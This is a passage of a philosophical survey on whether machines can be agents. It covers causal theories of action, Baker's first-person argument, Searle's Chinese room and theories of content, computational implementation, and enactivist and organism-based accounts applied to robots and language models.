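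Stout's solution is to treat action as the working of a mechanism that the agent embodies, rather than as a chain of events. If the wind blows open a window, which hits the switch of a tumble dryer, the wind has caused the washing to be dry but hasn't dried it. For the wind to dry the washing, the drying must be part of the working of a mechanism that the wind embodies. Likewise, someone posts a letter intentionally if its getting into the post is part of the working of a mechanism that she embodies. That mechanism must tend to produce whatever she should do, by some standard of practical rationality, to get the letter posted. When Ann presses the buttons, the mechanism is hers and not Tom's.

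Stout leaves "embodies" unexplained and calls this a challenge rather than an objection. The challenge is smaller than Davidson's, and it seems easy to meet for a robot that carries its own controller. It is harder to meet for a program that runs in one building and moves machines in another. But in principle a machine can satisfy the requirement of guidance as well as a person can.

### Is the agent only the place where it happens?

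Some critics think that even a perfect account of the right way would leave out the agent. If states in me cause other states, which cause my arm to rise, there seems to be nothing left for me to do. Thomas Nagel worried that, from an external point of view, a person's actions are just part of a wider flow of events that happens without anybody doing it. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

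The worry that a chain of inner causes leaves out the agent arises easily with machines. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a computer with states that resemble beliefs and desires. When it is in a certain informational state, the computer has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire-like state that its designer gave it and a 20 per cent chance of acting on that state. The designer therefore doesn't directly determine what the computer does, but O'Brien still finds it unclear whether the computer itself controls its behaviour. That seems right as far as the percentages go, because randomness makes a system harder to predict without giving it more control.

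David Velleman tried to solve the problem in 1992 by positing only more mental states. He thought the standard theory was adequate for defective actions, such as those of a person who says afterwards "It was my resentment speaking, not I". Since a person can disown her resentment or any other ordinary motive, Velleman looked for a motive that she can't disown and that could therefore play the agent's part. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether she has good reason to go along with this desire is already being moved by it.

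If this reply works for people, it should also work for machines, because Velleman defines the agent's part by what it does. A program could have a component that weighs the considerations for and against each of the program's other goals and strengthens the best-supported one.

But Alfred Mele objects that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also thinks that someone who acts half-heartedly is still taking part in what she does, though badly. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Alienation*, finds it odd that a theory would work for people who are depressed or out of control but fail for everyone else. She points out that a woman who puts on her coat, buys the evening paper and catches the bus home is not acting defectively, and we can explain what she does without adding a special desire. These objections seem decisive against Velleman's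 reply, though Mele's also make it less necessary.

Hornsby herself thinks the standard theory can't be repaired. She imagines Jane, who learns everything about the nerve impulses involved in moving an arm, but from an account that never mentions an organism. Jane won't find anyone moving an arm among these events, and Hornsby concludes that no combination of them could amount to a person's doing something. In her view, we have to start with a human being who can move her arm. That person raises her arm intentionally when it rises because she tries to raise it, and in trying she exercises her ability to move it. Hornsby accepts that this account is circular.

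She is right that the agent is the whole human being, but a functionalist can agree. A complete list of the voltages in a parity machine wouldn't mention a parity machine either, but the machine would still be there, and it would be the machine that emits "Odd", not its state S1. Similarly, a person's inner states may be how she acts, rather than something that acts in her place. Jane's puzzlement shows that her description leaves something unsaid, but the events she knows about could still be enough for an action.

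*Agent-causal* theorists accept the objection and add the agent to the list of causes. They hold that a person, as a thing that persists through time, causes her actions, and that this doesn't just mean that events inside her cause them. Brent (2017), in *Agent causation as a solution to the problem of action*, extends the idea to the whole course of a movement, which the agent brings about, sustains and controls. This handles the climber case well, because the climber's nerves, rather than the climber himself, loosened his grip.

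Agent causation explains very little. C. D. Broad complained that it doesn't explain why an action happens when it does. If a woman raises her arm at noon, the cause can't just be the woman, since she had been there all morning. Randolph Clarke raised the problem that things have their causal powers because of their properties. A stone breaks a window because it is heavy and moving fast, which seems to be causation by events again.

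If agent causation is real and irreducible, then agency is not just computation, and the standard theory is false of human beings too. But that wouldn't rule out artificial agents. A robot also persists through time, and it would take a further argument to show that people have this power and robots can't.

### Knowing what one is doing

A woman stirring soup while she looks out of the window can tell you what she is doing, and why, without checking. Elizabeth Anscombe called this self-knowledge "knowledge without observation" and thought it central to intention. In *Intention* (1957), she compares a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he did, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list is a mistake in the list itself.

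This suggests two things to look for in a machine. Its account of what it is doing should come from the state that guides its movement, and when the account and the movement don't match, it should correct the movement rather than the account. Rosie, the repair robot that can look up its own intentions, would meet both conditions. A program that inferred what it had been doing from a log of its own outputs would be like the detective. We need experiments to find out which of these a language model resembles.

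An agent can know what it is doing if its plan normally succeeds and it can notice when the plan fails. One might object that Rosie only has a record of what it is supposed to be doing, and that this record is false if the knob has jammed. But a person whose hand has gone numb can also be wrong about whether she is turning a knob, and we don't conclude from this that nobody ever knows such things.

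Another objection is that a robot learns where its arm is from sensors in its joints, which looks like observation. But people also feel where their limbs are. Anscombe denied only that we work out our position from "separably describable sensations". According to the encyclopedia, we don't work out that there is a goldfinch in front of us from such sensations either, yet seeing one is certainly observation.

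People's knowledge of their own reasons is even less reliable. In a 1977 review that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described many experiments in which people sincerely gave reasons that could not have been the ones they acted on. Anscombe's requirement would therefore exclude a good deal of human behaviour unless it were relaxed, and then it wouldn't exclude machines.

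### Can a machine think "I shall do it"?

Deviant chains and disappearing agents are as much a problem for people as for machines. Lynne Rudder Baker's argument is about machines alone. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, reasons as follows:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
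4. Therefore, machines are not agents.

Baker bases the second premise on Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that intending to do something means being disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". She argues that no name or description can replace this "I". Suppose a millionaire, J. Johnson, loses all memory of his past after kidnappers hit him on the head. He finds work on a sheep farm and reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed, so he now believes that he himself is wealthy, but not that J. Johnson is.

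Baker has two main arguments for the third premise. The first is that programs follow rules, and no rule leads from facts about someone to the thought that this person is me. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. The second is that a computer's "I" is just another name for the computer. A computer could answer correctly when asked about itself by name, yet describe a different computer whenever it used "I". By contrast, a woman who says "I have heartburn" may really be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose pain it is.

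The second argument shows only that a machine can misuse a word. The first is more interesting, but a simple robot can reproduce the difference between J. Johnson's two beliefs. Suppose a delivery robot receives a list on which Unit 7 has a low battery. It is Unit 7, but nothing in it connects that label to its own behaviour, so it carries on delivering. Later its own gauge registers "battery low", and it heads for the charger. The gauge doesn't need to name the robot, because its reading affects only what this robot does. The robot didn't need a rule to get from the list to the gauge, because an engineer built it to respond to the gauge. Baker may be right that nobody can reason their way into a first-person perspective from outside, but a machine might not need to acquire one that way.

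In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) replies to Baker by arguing that Castañeda's account of intention is too demanding even for people. If Thog the caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger, he would probably be eaten. The example is a little unfair to Baker, who says that people can form intentions without putting them into words. Berkich prefers Davidson's account, on which Thog needs only a favourable attitude to escaping and a belief that he will escape by climbing. This belief must be about Thog, but Berkich argues that Thog needn't think of himself *as* himself.

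That requirement is too weak. Unit 7 has the list entry about Unit 7, but the entry doesn't send it to the charger. An agent needs something between this and full self-consciousness, which Baker herself later described. In a passage that Berkich quotes, she gives a dog's reasoning as "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The dog has no concept of itself and doesn't need one, because it is automatically at the centre of its own world. Baker called this a *rudimentary* first-person perspective. She distinguished it from the *robust* kind, which she says in *Human Persons as Social Entities* requires a language. The robot's gauge gives it at least the functional part of what the dog has.

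Berkich also argues that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. She seems to be thinking of a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk. But machines can also get information from sensors, learn by trial and error, and write new programs. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and compared routes themselves. Berkich counts this as intention-formation, though "of the crudest sort", and grants that further argument is needed to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all.

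The rovers show that a machine's information needn't come from its programmer. But this doesn't answer Baker's point about rules, because a machine still follows rules when it learns. The better answer is that her point may apply to humans too. Children move from the dog's perspective to the robust one as they grow up, and Berkich notes that Baker doesn't explain exactly how. If their brains do this by computing, then a rule-governed process can produce a first-person perspective, and her third premise loses its main support. To keep the premise, she would have to show that brains do something in this process that no computation can.

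## Does computation leave out meaning and understanding?

Baker needed to name something that brains do and no computation can. John Searle proposed understanding. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burned one, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program with a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants could answer that he didn't. Some people in artificial intelligence concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

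### The Chinese room

Searle imagines himself in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a second batch of symbols and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to pass back out. He doesn't know that the first batch describes restaurants, the second tells a story involving hamburgers, and the third asks questions about the story. The symbols he passes out answer those questions, eventually as well as a native speaker would. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English ones.

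With the Chinese symbols, he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the more general argument that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that their states are about things.
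3. Form by itself is not enough for content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to support the claim that form is not enough for content. Reinterpreting a program can also support this claim. McCarthy's greedy John prefers $2.0 million to $1.0 million. If we decide that these numbers stand for litres of water in his cellar, every step of the program stays the same, but John now prefers more flooding to less.

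This threatens agency because an intention is to do something in particular. If nothing makes the program's numbers about money rather than flood water, there is no fact about which of them it is pursuing. If we say that it wants money, we are describing our own purposes in using it. The standard theory of action could not explain the program's behaviour either, since beliefs and desires make sense of behaviour only because of what they are about. Searle draws this conclusion about a robot controlled by a man inside it who follows rules for symbols. The man "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm", and according to Searle the robot doesn't either.

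### Could the whole room understand?

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. The whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a computer might understand something that its processor doesn't.

Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still can't tell which symbol means "hamburger".

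This assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. Jack Copeland denies it, pointing out that parts of our brains solve equations to help us catch cricket balls, although few of us could solve them ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an argument by David Cole. Suppose people ask the man in Chinese how tall he is, where he lives and what he had for breakfast. The answers come from the program and its data, so they won't be his. If anyone understands these questions, it is somebody other than the man, and his failure to understand them proves very little. Block and Cole compare the man who has memorised the program to someone with multiple personalities.

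The same distinction matters for action. Suppose the program controls a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, who knows nothing about it, follows the rules in his notebooks. He isn't guilty of the destruction, because he isn't the agent who caused it. But this doesn't show that the robot is the agent, since there may be no agent at all.

Searle has two more responses. The first is that if the man contains a separate Chinese system, all it knows is that one squiggle follows another, which repeats the claim in dispute. The second, better response is that a stomach also has inputs, outputs and a process in between that fits some program, so a defender of the systems reply must explain why stomachs don't understand anything. That is a reasonable demand, and pointing to the whole system doesn't meet it. The systems reply therefore shows that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow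 from "the man doesn't understand", but it gives no reason to think that the room does understand.

Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. A hand moves far too slowly to produce visible light. A man with a rule book would also be vastly slower than a brain, so our impression that there is no understanding in Searle's room may be unreliable, though this doesn't mean that a faster room would understand.

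### Adding a body

Children learn what hamburgers are partly by seeing and eating them. The robot reply is that a computer could learn in a similar way if it had a camera, arms and legs. Searle responds by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the motors, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols. Searle concludes that the robot has no beliefs or desires and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

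Searle adds that people who give the robot reply concede his main point, because they accept that a program needs connections to the world. He is right, but someone who builds robots can easily concede this. Jerry Fodor did in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that running the brain's program isn't sufficient for having beliefs, but he thought Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection. Other connections might be the right kind. Suppose hamburgers cause a certain symbol in the robot, and that symbol causes its arm to reach for them. These causal links are facts about the robot, whether or not anyone inside it knows about them.

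Some critics also deny that a running program is purely formal. Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are formal, that form isn't enough for crumbliness, and so that following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake. The parody shows that a program running on a machine can have effects that a printed program lacks. But it is only partly fair to Searle, because a recipe calls for flour, whereas a program could run on silicon chips or on water pipes and valves, and these machines need to share only their form. A functionalist can answer that the machines share a pattern of causes and effects, which is more than a pattern on paper.

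### Does behaviour settle it?

We know that other people understand Chinese only from how they behave, so it might seem unfair to deny that a computer understands it if the computer behaves the same way. Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He argues that what we attribute can't be a program and its output, because those can exist without a mind.

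This reply works only if the Chinese room has already shown that they can. Searle also concedes that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved just like us, as long as we knew nothing else about it. He thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. But we don't stop attributing beliefs to each other when we learn that neurotransmitters explain our behaviour. An explanation in terms of mechanisms can be compatible with one in terms of beliefs, so finding a program inside the robot isn't enough to defeat the evidence that it has mental states. The other-minds reply is therefore a good one about evidence, but it doesn't tell us what understanding is.

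### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle thinks his opponents confuse simulating something with duplicating it. A computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down, and he sees no reason why a simulation of understanding would understand anything. Computationalists answer that simulating a calculation does produce a real result.

The two examples support different conclusions because a storm requires moving air and water, while a simulation of one has only numbers that represent wind speed and rainfall. A calculation requires only that suitable steps lead from the right inputs to the right outputs, and a detailed enough simulation goes through those same steps.

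Searle doesn't accept this even for arithmetic. A computer that receives "2 plus 2" will print "4", but he denies that the symbol means anything to the computer. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add, and that we do the adding by using them. If so, calling the printed "4" a sum assumes that the machine's symbol stands for a number, which Searle disputes. Still, part of adding is turning some strings of digits into others, and a machine that simulates this part actually does it.

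Computation alone can carry out some parts of acting but can only simulate others. A program that compares two stored values and selects the higher one really does compare them, but it also needs a motor to shut a window. Neither example shows whether the stored values are the values *of* anything, such as a warm room.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle gives the example of his word processor, which simulates a typewriter and produces real text, though nobody would study it to learn how typewriters work. A program can therefore produce the same result as something else without working in the same way. This is a good reason not to assume that a planning program explains how people plan, but a weaker reason to deny that the program plans, since there could be more than one way of planning.

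### How could a machine's state be about something?

Searle holds that computers have only derived intentionality, which they get from the people who program and use them. Replying that computers process information doesn't help. If "information" implies meaning, we have to show that a computer's symbols have meaning before we can say that it processes information. If it doesn't imply meaning, then stomachs and rainstorms process information too. Anyone who thinks that agency is information processing needs to answer this dilemma.

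The usual answer is to explain how a physical state can be about something without anyone interpreting it. Suppose a robot patrols a New Zealand forest at night and leaves food for kiwis. It has an internal state, K, that normally occurs when a kiwi is in front of its camera and makes the robot put out food. There are four main accounts of what could make K about kiwis.

K may carry information about kiwis, in the sense that a signal carries information about whatever it reliably correlates with, as smoke does with fire. Information in this sense is less than full meaning but more than mere physical change, so it offers a way out of Searle's dilemma. But K might also occur when the robot sees a hedgehog in poor light. K would then correlate with kiwis *or* poorly lit hedgehogs, and it is hard to explain why K is a mistake when the robot sees a hedgehog. On this account, a machine can have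 a state about kiwis either because it learned to recognise them or because an engineer installed a kiwi detector.

On another account, K gets its content from its causal role among the robot's other states. K is connected to states for "bird" and "flightless", and together with a state for "hungry" it leads the robot to put out food. These connections explain how the robot could have a concept of a kiwi instead of just a detector. But if "bird" also gets its content only from its connections, understanding the whole network is like learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Searle's objection is strongest here, because the man in the room can follow such connections without knowing what any of the symbols mean. A machine could learn the connections from text alone, and the same doubt would apply to it.

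A machine's states might represent things partly through their structure, as a map does. A dot on a map can stand for a village partly because its distances from the other dots match the village's distances from other villages. Similarly, the robot's state K might belong to a world model in which kiwis leave their burrows after dark, feed by a stream and return before dawn. If real kiwis do this, the relations between the robot's states match the relations between kiwis, burrows and streams, and the robot can use the match to decide where to wait. The model would be wrong if it had the kiwis feeding at noon. On this account, what a machine's states are about depends on what it has learned about how the world works. A model-based system could therefore represent a good deal, while a model-free system that stored only the value of each action would represent very little. But the structure of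 the kiwi model might also fit hedgehogs that travel between a hedge and a pond, so something else has to determine which animals it represents.

Finally, K might be about kiwis because of its history. Suppose that during training the robot received a reward whenever a kiwi ate its food, and that this is why K came to control the food dispenser. K's function is then to detect kiwis, so its response to a hedgehog is an error. Of the four explanations of error, this is the best, but it has a strange consequence. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to create an exact copy of you, this "Swampman" would talk and behave as you do but have no beliefs, because its states would have the wrong history. Dretske thought that most artificial systems are in the same position. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his view seems to allow a machine to get the right history by learning.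 Butlin's condition for having goals of one's own is similar.

An agent's training history can also leave unsettled what its internal states represent. The CoinRun agent's training is as consistent with a state that represents the coin as with one that represents the end of the level.

The four accounts can all accept that a robot which learned from feeding kiwis has a state about them, but they differ over other machines:

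| Account | An exact copy of the robot that came about by chance | A program that learned about kiwis only from text |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, if K correlates with kiwis | Only indirectly, through the people who wrote the text |
| Causal role | Yes | Yes |
| Structural match | Yes, if the copy includes a world model | Yes, as far as its model matches how kiwis live |
| Selection history | No | It depends on what the training selected for |

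Combining the accounts seems more promising than choosing one. K's history and its connection to real birds could determine that it is about kiwis, while its causal role and the world model could determine what the robot takes kiwis to be like. Experiments could help answer whether language models have states of this kind. Even with a state like K, the robot would *want* to feed kiwis only if another state represented kiwis being fed and guided the robot towards making that happen.

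Searle accepts none of these accounts, because he thinks that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He thinks that all intentionality is derived, even ours, because attributing beliefs to people is also a way of predicting them. But being about something seems different from being interpreted as about something. Suppose a robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because it has detected that it is there, and an onlooker thinks the sentence is about some other robot. The most natural description is that the onlooker has misinterpreted the sentence, which is possible only if it was already about something.

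### Is a wall running a word processor?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that the man is running a certain program. He later decided that he had conceded too much. He argued that physics describes mass and electric charge but not 0s and 1s, and that a voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. He concluded that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program.

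The claim that agency is computation would also fail if what a woman is computing depended on how an onlooker labels her molecules. Whether she is shutting a window doesn't depend on those labels, so her acting couldn't consist in computing.

Putnam had given a more detailed argument of this kind in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) presents it using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's surroundings are always changing, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. We can therefore call its conditions during the seven minutes s1 to s7. Now let A stand for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6". The rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine would. We could do the same for a much longer sequence of states, such as those a program for a mind might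 go through.

Chalmers first replies that a real implementation must also behave correctly in other circumstances, much as Block argued about the bucket of water. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that was neither A nor B. The labels also don't cover any states of the machine that didn't occur in those seven minutes.

He then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a "dial", a part that stays wherever it is put. Different dial settings can stand for different starting points. Under suitable labels, the rock now implements every machine of this simple kind that takes no input, including the states that never come up. Relabelling is harder if the machine must respond to inputs, but it still works if the system keeps a record of them. For example, a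 device that outputs 0 whatever number you give it would, with a dial and a record of its inputs, count as working out whether each number is prime before outputting 0.

To solve this, Chalmers uses the fact that a computer's overall state consists of the states of many components, and what each does next depends on the states of others. He requires an implementation to have a separate physical region for each component, and these regions must affect one another in the right way whatever combination of states they are in. A false implementation could meet this condition only if every region contained a record of all the others. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No wall or rock is anything like this, but Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and that his definition needs a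 further condition to exclude it.

Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid the result that every wall runs every program, but that computation would still depend on an observer. An object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, he said, but it wouldn't function as a chair until someone used it as one. Chalmers has a good answer, because his definition refers only to parts, states and causes. An observer can choose which of a computer's many computations to describe, but can't make a false description true. If Searle reserved the word "computation" for systems that have users, a defender of the identity claim could say instead that agency is a certain kind of causal organisation, because her claim didn't require computation to be anything more.

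It may still seem odd that anything about a mind should depend on what *would* have happened. Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking an idle connection could change someone's conscious experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker version of Putnam's result, namely that over a limited time any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given machine on a particular run. This could be a serious problem for the view that consciousness is computation, but it is much less of a problem for agency, which plainly does involve what would have happened. A rat presses a lever *for* food only if it would press less once it no longer wanted the food, and a person guides her hand only if she would correct it when it strayed.

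### Computing as a function

On Chalmers's account, even a rock performs some trivial computation. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computing Mechanisms* that this is still too broad, because computer scientists don't regard hurricanes or digestive systems as computing. He defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to turn strings of digits into other strings according to a general rule. A "digit" here is a type of state that the mechanism treats in the same way despite small physical differences, such as any voltage close enough to a certain value. By this definition, a hurricane doesn't compute because it has no function, and a stomach doesn't because its function is to digest food.

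Functions also explain how a computation can go wrong. Suppose a damaged calculator answers 5 when someone enters 2 + 2. If computing were only a matter of cause and effect, we could say that the calculator had correctly computed some other mathematical function. Piccinini can say that it failed to add, because adding was its function. This also helps explain why the robot malfunctioned when its overlong plan overwrote its gripper setting, since no component had the function of letting plans spill into other parts of memory. The idea might even apply to the climber whom nobody designed, since biologists attribute functions to organs.

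Piccinini takes no position on what functions ultimately are. A calculator's function seems to depend on the people who make and use it, so whether it computes could still depend on an observer, as Searle argued. If agency were computation in Piccinini's sense, whether a machine was acting might depend partly on what somebody had built it for. The claim that agency is computation is therefore easier to defend with a definition like Chalmers's.

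In a more recent proposal with Anderson, Piccinini excludes false implementations without relying on functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the proposal with a rock that warms up in the morning sun. We can label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, as if the rock were switching between two states. Because the rock keeps warming, we can also tell from its temperature how many switches it has made, which we couldn't tell from a 0 or a 1. Anderson and Piccinini require a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for, so they conclude that the rock isn't computing this sequence.

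All of these definitions answer the objection about the wall but not the one about the Chinese room. Piccinini says explicitly that computing doesn't require representing anything. It could be an objective fact that a machine computes, even if none of its states are about kiwis, money or numbers.

### What Searle allows

Searle says that machines can obviously think, because we are machines of a certain kind. He thinks that an artificial brain with neurons enough like ours could think, and that one with a different chemistry might. He even allows that a digital computer can think, if a digital computer is anything that runs a program, since people run many programs. He denies only that something could think solely because it runs the right program.

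That conclusion is compatible with most of the accounts of content above. If K is about kiwis because of its links to real birds or its training history, then a copy of the program without those links or that history might be about nothing. In that case, no program is sufficient for agency, and the identity claim is false as it stands. But a slightly weaker claim could still be true, that a machine is an agent if it runs the right program and has the right connections to the world. Some of Searle's early critics went further, replying that engineers would eventually build whatever causal processes a mind turns out to need. His only objection was that "artificial intelligence" would then no longer stand for the interesting claim that thinking is computation.

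Searle believed that a machine could think only if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and that these powers probably depend on biochemistry. The Chinese room argument can't establish this, because it shows at most that running a program isn't enough for thought, not what else is needed. Searle treated whether something with a different chemistry could have these powers as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could occur in something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's.

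## Does agency require life or consciousness?

Searle believed that a thinking machine would need causal powers like the brain's, but he did not settle which of those powers matter. Some biologists and philosophers are more specific about what computers lack. They think that a living thing has goals because it must keep acting to go on existing. A bacterium, for example, soon falls apart if it stops taking in food, whereas a laptop can stay switched off for a year and remain intact. On this view, a machine with nothing at stake has no goals of its own, however well it plans.

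This idea is central to *enactivism*, an approach in cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies instead of inner computations. Other philosophers think agency requires consciousness, because a system that experiences nothing may have no reasons of its own.

### What a bacterium has

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), begin with what most definitions of an agent share: a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They derive three conditions from this:

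1. *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, instead of relying on an observer to say where it begins and ends.
2. *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its activity, because it changes how it interacts with its surroundings.
3. *Normativity*: it does this according to norms that come from within it, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemical reactions keep one another going and rebuild the membrane around them. Whatever anyone else thinks, sugar is good for the bacterium because it sustains those reactions, and poison is bad because it stops them. The bacterium gets to the sugar by changing how its flagella rotate.

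The second condition excludes a kitten whose mother is warming it, because the mother is the one acting, even though the kitten gets what it needs. The third excludes the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which come from the person's own body but don't follow any of her norms. But an agent doesn't have to supply the energy for everything it does. A man who dives off a cliff falls much as a man who slips does, but the diver started his fall with his own muscles.

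The full definition is more abstract. An agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network must also change its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency without reference to cells or chemistry, and conclude that life is sufficient for it but not necessary.

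### A thermostat and a robot that recharges itself

A thermostat is not an agent by this definition. It doesn't produce or repair itself, and it will last about as long in a cold room as in a warm one, so the temperature matters only to the people who set it.

A robot that seeks its charger is a harder case. W. Grey Walter's small wheeled "tortoises", built in the mid-twentieth century, were supposed to do this. A modern version might head for its charger whenever its battery falls to 20 per cent, but it wouldn't make its own wheels, and an engineer would have chosen the 20 per cent. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably deny that it is an agent, since they say that people usually treat a robot as an individual only because its parts are joined together and the whole is useful to somebody, and that systems which satisfy only norms imposed from outside are not good models of agency.

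But their definition is about processes rather than parts. Current drives the robot's motors, the motors take the robot to the charger, and the charger restores the current. Each process depends on another and would run down without it, and steering towards the charger keeps them all going. Taken literally, the definition seems to include the robot while it is running.

| System | Maintains itself as an individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norms from its own survival? |
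|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that seeks its charger | Arguably, while running | Yes | Arguably |

Barandiaran and colleagues themselves reach these verdicts on the bacterium, the tremor and the kitten. They could exclude the robot by requiring the system as a whole to do the regulating, rather than a separate controller with a fixed rule. They consider this requirement implicit in the definition. But a human reflex also works largely independently of the rest of the body, and they list reflexes among the problems they haven't solved. It seems simplest to accept that the robot is at least close to being a very primitive agent.

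*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) sets a stricter standard by making natural agency depend on an organism's ability to manufacture itself. It argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, so algorithms will never be more than tools. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) also traces an organism's goals to the way it maintains its own organisation, and concludes that agency is fundamentally not computational. This standard excludes the robot, but it is less clear why building its own parts should matter so much to whether a system has goals.

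Self-maintenance may also be too common to distinguish agents from other things. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) points out that some non-living chemical processes sustain themselves without having any goals. A candle flame, for example, melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that a flame does nothing to find more wax. The paper also objects that self-maintenance doesn't identify whose good the norms serve, and this is harder to answer. A honeybee that stings an intruder usually dies, and the hive benefits. If norms come from survival, we still need to know whether the bee or the hive is the agent that has them.

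### Why language models fail the test

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They grant that if minds are defined by computation over representations, it is difficult to deny that these models have agency, because the models draw suitable inferences from a good deal of information about the world. They think this shows that the computational definition is too broad.

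On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that it is hard even to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed mathematical operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. None of these produces or sustains itself. On normativity, they point out that engineers choose the measure of error used to train the model, and that the model loses nothing if it answers badly. They add that a model detects its mistakes only when someone prompts it to check. This is their weakest point, because they also report that developers now build self-checking into "reasoning" models.

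Barandiaran and Almendros give a more qualified verdict on interactional asymmetry. A plain language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, but a model with tools and memory can write a plan, follow it, and revise it based on what happens. They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself by leaving notes. They accept that tools and memory make the model more of a source of what it does, but say it would still have to meet the other two conditions to be an agent.

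Barandiaran and Almendros don't conclude that language models are trivial. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", meaning that it lets people converse with a vast body of human writing. Its outputs are organised around purposes because the texts it learned from were, and further training keeps its outputs within bounds people find sensible. It can also become part of a person's agency. When a writing program keeps suggesting the rest of a sentence, the writer may accept words as her own that she never quite thought of. They call this *midtended* agency, because the intention takes shape partly between the person and the machine.

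### Goals with a history

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin also take organisms as their model, but they explain an organism's goals mainly by its history. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, want to show how a whole organism can cause its actions, so that the agent doesn't disappear into a chain of inner events. They propose eight conditions, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

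1. It has a boundary and stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
2. It persists through time.
3. It is active without waiting for a stimulus.
4. Its parts work as an integrated whole.
5. Its lowest-level physical state does not fully determine what happens next.
6. Different low-level states can play the same role in it.
7. Its history explains why it responds as it does.
8. Its norms belong to the whole system and not to its parts.

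The brain illustrates the third condition. Brain imaging suggests that a particular task typically adds only 1 or 2 per cent to the background activity in the relevant areas, so stimuli adjust activity that is already under way rather than starting it. The sixth condition is more familiar. A neuron may fire whenever enough impulses arrive within a certain period, regardless of their exact timing. If a different pattern of impulses would have had the same effect, then the neuron fired because enough impulses arrived, not because they arrived in that particular pattern.

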